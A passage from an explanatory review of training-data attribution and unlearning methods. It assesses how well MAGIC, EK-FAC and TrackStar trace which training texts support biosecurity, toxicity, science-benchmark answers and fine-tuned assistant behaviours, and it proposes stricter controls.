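P would not change the finished model because the parameter is already at 4, the value P moves it toward. A method that uses only the finished model would therefore give P a score of zero, although P contributed to the output. MAGIC works backward from the output one step at a time. Q's step moved the parameter by 2, so Q scores 2. That step also halved the effect of earlier steps, because it closed half the gap between the parameter and Q's target. P had moved the parameter by 2, so P scores 1.

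Removing both documents lowers the parameter by 4, to 0, but their scores add up to only 3. Scores that are exact for small changes can still give a wrong prediction for removing a group of documents.

### The effect of removing the top tenth

Quirke and colleagues combined the questions in the robust subset into a single query, kept the four-option format, and scored every token. When they retrained the model without the top-scoring 10% of tokens, the loss on the evaluation questions rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%.

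This difference is evidence that the scores found tokens that mattered for these questions, since noisy or arbitrary scores would be unlikely to produce it. How much the tokens mattered is less clear. If the loss is the usual cross-entropy, a rise of 0.062 lowers the answer's probability by about 6% on average, for example from 0.40 to 0.376, while random removal lowers it by about 0.3%. The ratio of these effects looks large partly because random removal did almost nothing.

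The paper doesn't report how much fine-tuning had lowered the loss. Removing a tenth of the tokens reversed most of what the model had learned if the loss had fallen by 0.07, but less than a tenth of it if the loss had fallen by 0.7. Quirke and colleagues also don't report accuracy, which may have changed little. They describe only one set of questions, so they probably measured the loss on the same questions they had used to compute the scores. Testing on new questions about the same subjects would show whether the tokens carried knowledge that applies more widely.

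Removing a token also differs from removing a document, because the surrounding text stays intact. Bergson, the researchers' software library, sets the token's weight in the training loss to zero, so the model is no longer trained to predict the token but still receives it as context. If a developer removed "trehalose" from document A, the model could still use the word to predict those that follow. The top tenth might also be scattered over thousands of papers, with no paper containing enough of it to count as the source.

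### A control that shares the query's words

Random tokens are a weak baseline. Many are commas or common words that the model already predicts well, so removing them has little effect. MAGIC probably chose more technical terms, but a keyword search or a rule that removed rare words would too. The random control was mostly biology, since 85% of the data came from the forget set, but it wasn't matched to the flagged tokens in wording or exact subject.

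The experiment lacks a control that removes an equal number of tokens chosen by BM25. This formula ranks whole texts, so the researchers would have to adapt it. They could rank passages by their overlap with the questions and remove the best matches until they reached 13 million tokens, but many of those tokens would be common words. A fairer control would give each word its BM25 weight and remove occurrences of the highest-weighted words in the questions.

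If this raised the loss by about 0.06, MAGIC would have done no better than word matching in this test, whereas an increase of only 0.01 would mean that MAGIC had detected something word matching does not.

An even stricter control would remove unflagged instances of the same words. For every flagged "trehalose", the researchers would remove an unflagged one from another sentence, such as one in a price list of sugars. Any remaining difference would have to come from the context.

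Other studies have run parts of this comparison. Nadkarni and colleagues replaced documents chosen with BM25 during pretraining, and suggest that influence functions could choose the documents instead. Berdoz and colleagues removed the top-ranked training texts for sentences that their small model had generated, then retrained it. Their baselines included BM25 and random samples. Jiao and colleagues argue that BM25 did well in older fact-tracing tests because the queries and their sources shared words. When they altered the data to break this overlap, attribution methods did better than BM25, and removing the examples these methods chose had the largest effect on the model's factual answers. MAGIC might therefore beat a keyword control in biosecurity too, but comparing it with the random control can't establish that.

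The training data also made the task easier than tracing knowledge in a web corpus. WMDP's forget set includes papers that the benchmark's developers used to write the questions. In Quirke and colleagues' experiment, such papers came from a collection that made up most of the training text. In a pretraining corpus, they would be scattered among hundreds of millions of documents, some of which would state the same facts in other words.

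### How accurate the methods are

Quirke and colleagues measured the accuracy of four methods in a separate experiment. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on encyclopedia text and retrained it 400 times on different subsets. They then compared the predicted and measured effects on 50 queries:

| Method | How it estimates influence | Linear datamodeling score |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Works back through every training step | 0.983 |
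| SOURCE | Divides training into a few segments and treats gradients and curvature as constant within each | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | Uses gradients and curvature from one copy of the model | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | Uses compressed and normalized gradients from one copy | 0.184 |

Most of the evidence on shared words and shared ideas comes from the two least accurate methods in this table. The Anthropic and Cohere studies used EK-FAC, and Chang and colleagues used TrackStar. An irrelevant document may therefore appear near the top of their rankings, or a relevant one may be missing, because of an error in the method.

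The comparison is somewhat unfair to the other methods, because MAGIC predicts what would have happened to one specific model. The test retrains with the same starting parameters and data order, so only the choice of data changes. Ilyas and Engstrom explain that earlier methods aim to predict the average result over many training runs, and they consider predicting the result for a single model harder. TrackStar's normalization also discards information about the size of an effect, which may matter little for finding relevant passages but matters when adding up the effects of a whole subset.

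MAGIC's accuracy can vary between removals, even with a score of 0.983. Ilyas and Engstrom found that its predictions were nearly perfect when they removed a random 1% of the data and became less accurate as they removed more, up to 20%. In their biosecurity test, Quirke and colleagues removed the top-ranked 10%. They checked that the loss rose but didn't report a linear datamodeling score for that model.

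### Why MAGIC is hard to use on pretraining

MAGIC has to retrace the training run, which requires the model's state at many points during the run. Developers of open-weight models often publish only the final parameters. Even when everything needed is available, each query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, according to Ilyas and Engstrom. O'Brien and colleagues needed about 15,600 GPU hours to train one model. One MAGIC query for that model would therefore take roughly 47,000 to 78,000 GPU hours, and tracing the 868 robust questions separately would take 868 times as much.

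Quirke and colleagues avoided this by combining the questions, which gives a single ranking for all of them and can't show which text supports which answer. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) choose a few informative weighted combinations of queries, measure each with one pass back through training, and estimate the individual scores from the results. Their methods outperformed existing alternatives with the same amount of compute, but the largest language model they tested had 92 million parameters.

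The method also needs smooth training, in which a slightly larger change in a document's weight produces a slightly larger effect. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom found that starting from a model that has already trained for a few hundred steps often fixes this, but MAGIC then can't score the text used in those steps.

Long runs can also make the gradient too large to store. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) applied MAGIC to an 86-million-parameter model that was learning arithmetic from scratch. The gradient grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step as it was computed backward through 30,518 steps. Over the whole run, this compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰, but the usual 32-bit number format can hold values only up to about 10³⁸. Nearly 45% of the text blocks received no finite score. Capping the gradient's size gave every block a score, but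 the linear datamodeling scores were only 0.17 and 0.22 in two runs.

Scoring influence over short stretches of training worked much better. In four windows of 100 steps on a 152-million-parameter model, the linear datamodeling score was between 0.86 and 0.99. A plain dot product of gradients scored close to zero on the same tests. But a short window covers only the text the model reads during those steps, not the text it learned from earlier.

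Lee and colleagues also found that a ranking could be accurate for one run and useless for another. They scored the same blocks of text in runs with different random seeds, batch sizes or optimizers, and the correlations between the rankings ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. This is a serious problem for a developer who wants to use one model's scores to choose data for the next. Paulo and colleagues found far better agreement between fine-tuning runs, so the result may depend on the task, the method or the stage of training.

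The kinds of text that mattered varied much less across runs. Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts made up more than twice their usual share of the 5% most helpful blocks. They were equally common among the 5% most harmful blocks, so an auditor who looks only at the top of a ranking could wrongly conclude that these kinds of text consistently help. In a separate test, the researchers removed all the worked examples and continued training. The model then solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after removing an equal number of random blocks. The worked examples had the same format as the test problems, so their importance can't be attributed to arithmetic alone.

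These problems don't invalidate Quirke and colleagues' experiment, because their fine-tuning run lasted only about 1,000 steps and started from a pretrained model, where MAGIC should work better than in training from scratch. But because of these problems, we can't assume the result extends to the 550 billion tokens of the original training.

### Influence functions in a search for toxic text

For a pretraining corpus, developers would mostly have to rely on less exact methods such as EK-FAC. Coalson and colleagues tested EK-FAC by searching for toxic text. They trained a 160-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of web text and averaged the gradients of many toxic replies into one query. They then removed the most influential documents and retrained the model from scratch.

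Removing up to 10% of the documents lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half lowered it by 33% but also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Simpler filters did better. Filtering with a list of offensive words lowered the main toxicity measure from 0.557 to 0.413 (26%), and filtering with a classifier for toxic text lowered it to 0.339 (39%). Neither filter made the model worse at predicting web text.

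Coalson and colleagues found that the highest-ranked documents often contained common tokens unrelated to toxicity, such as punctuation and "the". They corrected for this by subtracting the average gradient of harmless replies from that of toxic ones, then scored individual tokens. With these changes and a new training method, toxicity fell to 0.101. But the new training method penalizes the model for predicting the flagged tokens, so the drop isn't due to better attribution alone.

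The failure may not extend to scientific knowledge. Toxicity is a style that a model can learn from a wide range of texts, whereas O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small subset of documents. If so, removing the right documents should affect WMDP scores more than it affects toxicity. The result still shows that an influence ranking can do worse than a word list at finding harmful text to remove.

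An auditor could use the same subtraction for biosecurity, with harmless four-option biology questions in place of the harmless replies. This should lower the scores of texts that help with biology in general, which would suit a developer who wants to keep them. But a low score would no longer be evidence that a text played no part in the hazardous answer.

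## Regions of the training corpus that support science benchmarks

Lee and colleagues found that the rankings of individual blocks of text hardly agreed between training runs, but the kinds of text that mattered changed much less. It may therefore be more reliable to ask which kinds of text support an ability than which documents do. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) did this for four benchmarks, two of them about science, in *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, which they presented at COLM, a conference on language models, as *Capability Provenance in Language Models*. They then tested the result with unlearning. For a benchmark about social situations, unlearning high-influence text did clearly more damage than unlearning other text on the same topic, but for the science benchmarks it made almost no difference.

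### Averaging scores over 576 kinds of text

The study used OLMo3-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from the research institute Ai2, which also published the training corpus. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack to trace social reasoning* (2026) explains that the published corpus was necessary because tracing works only if researchers can confirm that the model trained on the documents in question.

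Without duplicates, the corpus has about 1.26 billion documents. Matlin and colleagues used existing classifiers to sort 1.1 billion of them by topic, such as Health or Literature, and by format, such as tutorial or news article. The 24 topics and 24 formats make 576 combinations, which they call bins. They sampled up to 10,000 documents from each bin, 5.68 million in total, and used TrackStar to score each one for the questions in four multiple-choice benchmarks. SocialIQA covers everyday social situations and ARC-Challenge science problems that take some reasoning. The other two, the STEM and social science parts of MMLU, mainly test knowledge.

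The researchers considered the scores of single documents too noisy to interpret. They cited earlier findings that such scores change with the approximation used, don't capture interactions between documents and are inconsistent across tasks. So they averaged the scores over all the documents in a bin and all the questions in a benchmark.

Averaging many scores can reveal small differences in influence between types of text. Suppose health papers have a true average influence 0.5 units above that of travel blogs, but single scores have a standard deviation of 10. Comparing one paper with one blog reveals almost nothing. The average of 10,000 scores has a standard error of 10 / √10,000, or 0.1, so the difference of 0.5 can be detected.

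Averaging does not remove an error that affects a whole bin. If exam sheets score high just because they have lettered options, their average will be high too.

A bin with a high average may contribute less in total than a larger bin with a lower average. Academic writing on science and technology accounts for 44 million documents and 14% of the tokens, while customer support pages about literature number about 34,000. Sampling both equally gives a usable estimate for the small bin, but a developer deciding what to remove also needs to know their sizes. When Matlin and colleagues weighted the bins by their tokens, technical texts and tutorials contributed most to SocialIQA, although customer support pages about literature had the highest average.

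### The kinds of text that scored high

SocialIQA's scores across the 576 bins correlated with those of the other three benchmarks at 0.22 or less, while those three correlated with one another at 0.76 to 0.86. Customer support pages about literature scored 16 standard deviations above the average bin for SocialIQA. These pages are short, averaging 245 words, and are full of "I" and "you".

For ARC-Challenge and both parts of MMLU, technical documentation scored highest among the formats. All three also had the same top bin, documentation on industrial subjects such as mining, farming and manufacturing. Such documentation plausibly helps with engineering questions, but it is harder to see how it would help with questions about psychology or economics. The scores may reflect something else the three benchmarks have in common, such as dense factual prose or the style of an exam. A high average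 score for a bin therefore doesn't show that its texts contain the knowledge a benchmark tests.

### Unlearning high-influence text

Matlin and colleagues did not retrain the model, which would have been very expensive. Their unlearning method works with two gradients at each step: r, the direction that would make a varied set of retained texts more probable, and f, the direction that would make the forget set more probable. It moves the parameters along

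r / ‖r‖ − f / ‖f‖

Dividing each gradient by its length keeps either from dominating. Training normally stops when the forget set is as improbable under the trained model as shuffled copies of the same documents were under the original model. The method changes only a small set of parameters added to the attention layers.

For each topic and benchmark, the researchers unlearned the 200 documents with the highest scores. In a separate run, they unlearned random documents from the same topic. If accuracy falls by 3 points in the first run and by 1.4 in the second, the difference is 1.6 points. With 24 topics and three repetitions, they had 72 such differences per benchmark. The table gives the medians in percentage points:

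| Benchmark | Original accuracy | Median extra damage from high-influence text | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 80.3% | +1.60 | +1.30 to +2.20 |
| MMLU STEM | 59.7% | +0.20 | −0.03 to +0.55 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | 75.2% | +0.17 | −0.18 to +0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | 83.4% | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

Only the SocialIQA result is convincing. The difference for MMLU STEM amounts to about six of 3,018 questions. It was statistically significant in a test that pooled all 72 differences, but not in one that first averaged the three repetitions for each topic. For ARC-Challenge, random text did slightly more damage, the opposite of the expected effect, but the difference is only about three of 1,172 questions. The researchers measured accuracy on the same benchmarks they had used to compute the scores, which should have made an effect easier to find.

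The size of the control sets is unclear. The paper describes them as equal in size to the high-influence sets, but HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), a later data page for the study, lists 200 high-influence documents and 1,000 random ones. If the second description is right, the SocialIQA result is more impressive, because a fifth as many documents did more damage. The small and reversed results would be harder to interpret, because the larger control sets could have hidden a real advantage for the high-influence documents.

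The experiment gives little reason to think that a high-scoring science text matters more for STEM questions than another text on the same topic.

### Same-topic and word-matched controls

Comparing with text on the same topic is a stricter test than comparing with random text. Suppose an auditor unlearns 200 high-influence health texts and, as a control, 200 random web pages, most of them product pages, news and blogs. Accuracy on medical questions would probably fall more after unlearning the health texts, even if the ranking within Health were arbitrary, because any 200 health texts might have the same effect. If the control texts also come from Health, the difference in topic can't explain a larger drop.

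Matlin and colleagues matched the control texts by topic but not by format, so the high-influence texts may have included far more manuals and academic papers. The high-influence texts may also have shared more words with the questions than the control texts did.

A control matched for lexical overlap would address the second problem. For each high-influence document, the auditor would pick an unflagged document from the same bin with a similar length and BM25 score. For document A, the encyclopedia entry on trehalose and dried yeast, a random control might be an advertisement for shoes, and a same-topic control might be an article on volcanoes. A word-matched control could be an article on the sugars in mushrooms and yeast extract that mentions trehalose repeatedly but never discusses drying. If unlearning A damaged the yeast answer more than unlearning the mushroom article did, shared vocabulary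 would be an unlikely explanation.

The *DataDignity* articles from which Li and colleagues removed the answer would be an even closer match. For SocialIQA, a word-matched control could show how much of the 1.6 points comes from conversational vocabulary. For the science benchmarks, high-influence text did not clearly stand out even against the easier control.

### Why the effect on science questions was so small

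Scientific knowledge may be spread over too many documents for this test. Unlearning can suppress a fact even if hundreds of other documents contain it, because it changes the model rather than the corpus. But 200 documents cover few of the facts needed to answer 3,018 questions. SocialIQA may depend more on a few general skills, which a small forget set could disturb. The sample also contained only about one in 4,400 of the academic texts on science and technology. It excluded Wikipedia, research preprints and a collection of math pages because the classifiers were designed for ordinary web text. Many of the best sources for STEM questions therefore could not be selected for unlearning.

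The scores may also be weak. TrackStar did worst in Quirke and colleagues' comparison of methods, and most influence methods did poorly in CATT when many documents taught the same fact. Averaging over a whole benchmark can also give a low rank to a document that explains a specific fact. If a document raises the score of one question by 30 units and does nothing for the other 3,017, its average is 0.01, so it ranks below a document that raises every question by 0.05. Finally, the query gradients came from a version of OLMo3 with further training as an assistant, but Matlin and colleagues unlearned the documents from the original pretrained model.

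One of their comparisons supports this explanation. Industrial documentation was the top bin for MMLU STEM, so they unlearned the 200 most influential documents on industrial topics. The change in MMLU STEM was 0.04 times the average change in the other three benchmarks. When they unlearned the most influential documents from the whole corpus, the ratio was 0.78. Restricting the documents to the topic of the top-scoring bin evidently made unlearning less specific to STEM.

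Unlearning itself seems to have been imprecise. In runs that each unlearned 2,000 documents from one topic, Religion caused the largest drop in MMLU STEM, 1.3 points. ARC-Challenge accuracy barely changed, even in the 25 runs that targeted it. It fell by an average of 0.3 points in those runs, while accuracy on SocialIQA, which wasn't the target, fell by 1.8. SocialIQA seems easy to damage by unlearning, which may have made a difference between two forget sets easier to detect there.

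Finally, the groups may have been too coarse. Matlin and colleagues scored text by bin but unlearned it by topic, and Science & Technology includes mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and engineering. If only a few of the 200 documents were about genetics, a loss on genetics questions could be too small to notice in the result for the whole benchmark. The medians also cover all 24 topics, including fashion and travel, where the choice of pages probably matters little for STEM questions. The median could therefore be close to zero even if high-influence text mattered a great deal within Science & Technology.

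### A retraining test to separate the explanations

Retraining could help to distinguish these possibilities. Researchers could go back to an earlier copy of the model, as Nadkarni and colleagues did, and repeat a stretch of training without selected science texts. They would need three sets of equal size: the texts with the highest scores, a word-matched control, and texts that a reader had identified as stating the answers. They would also need to repeat the test with larger and smaller sets, and within a narrow subject such as genetics.

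| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Imprecise unlearning | Leaving out high-influence text does more damage than leaving out the control, although unlearning showed no such difference |
| Weak scores | High-influence text and the control do equal damage, but the texts chosen by a reader do more |
| Groups too coarse | High-influence text does more damage than the control within genetics, but not within science as a whole |
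| Widely spread knowledge | All three sets do similar damage, which is small at first and grows with the amount of text removed |

More than one explanation could be true, in which case the results might be mixed. The largest sets should at least have a measurable effect, as filtering biology text did in *Deep Ignorance*. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing an unwanted domain's tokens from pretraining made 1.8-billion-parameter models 7,000 times less compute-efficient in that domain, and that the effect grew with scale. Filtering was also ten times more robust than a leading unlearning method to fine-tuning meant to restore the ability. These results show that a model can depend heavily on a domain as a whole, even if unlearning 200 of its documents changes little.

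### Removing flagged fine-tuning examples

A retraining experiment on assistant behavior produced a similar result. In a 2026 report on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Rosser and Lee describe fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on about 25,000 examples. They studied seven behaviors, including using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests.

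They scored every example for each behavior with several methods, including EK-FAC, a classifier applied to the model's activations, and another language model applied to the text. They then removed the highest-scoring 10% or 25%, fine-tuned the model again from the same starting point, and compared it with a model fine-tuned after removing an equal number of random examples. For most behaviors, removing the flagged examples had no more effect than removing random ones. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the top 10% didn't make the model produce such phrases less often.

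Refusal was the exception, because removing the examples flagged by the classifier or the language model reduced it more than random removal did. Rosser and Lee also trained a model only on coding problems, which did not increase refusal. When they added the flagged refusal examples to the training data, the model began to refuse.

The methods could find harmful examples when the source was distinct. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations and removed half of the mixture:

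| Examples removed | Rate of harmful answers |
|---|---|
| None | 18.7% |
| Random half | 13.9% |
| Half ranked highest by EK-FAC | 12.2% |
| Half ranked highest by the activation classifier | 2.7% |
| Half ranked highest by the language model | 0% |

This makes it unlikely that all the methods were too weak for the main experiment, although EK-FAC did little better than chance in both.

Rosser and Lee think most of the behaviors were already in the model before fine-tuning, as parts of an assistant persona. Almost any conversation or worked solution could then bring out the whole persona, so no small group of examples would be responsible for one trait. In support of this, training on coding problems alone produced most of the behaviors, though some were weaker. Filtering worked somewhat better when the researchers started from an earlier copy of the model, which had seen less assistant-like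 text. They also consider it possible that fine-tuning teaches the behaviors through faint signals in nearly all the examples.

The experiment concerned behaviors rather than knowledge. Coding problems may bring out a habit of presenting both sides, but they can't supply the name of a receptor that the model has never encountered. The result therefore doesn't predict that removing science papers from a pretraining corpus would fail. It does suggest that researchers running tests like that of Quirke and colleagues should measure what the model can answer before fine-tuning, because leaving out fine-tuning text cannot remove knowledge from pretraining.
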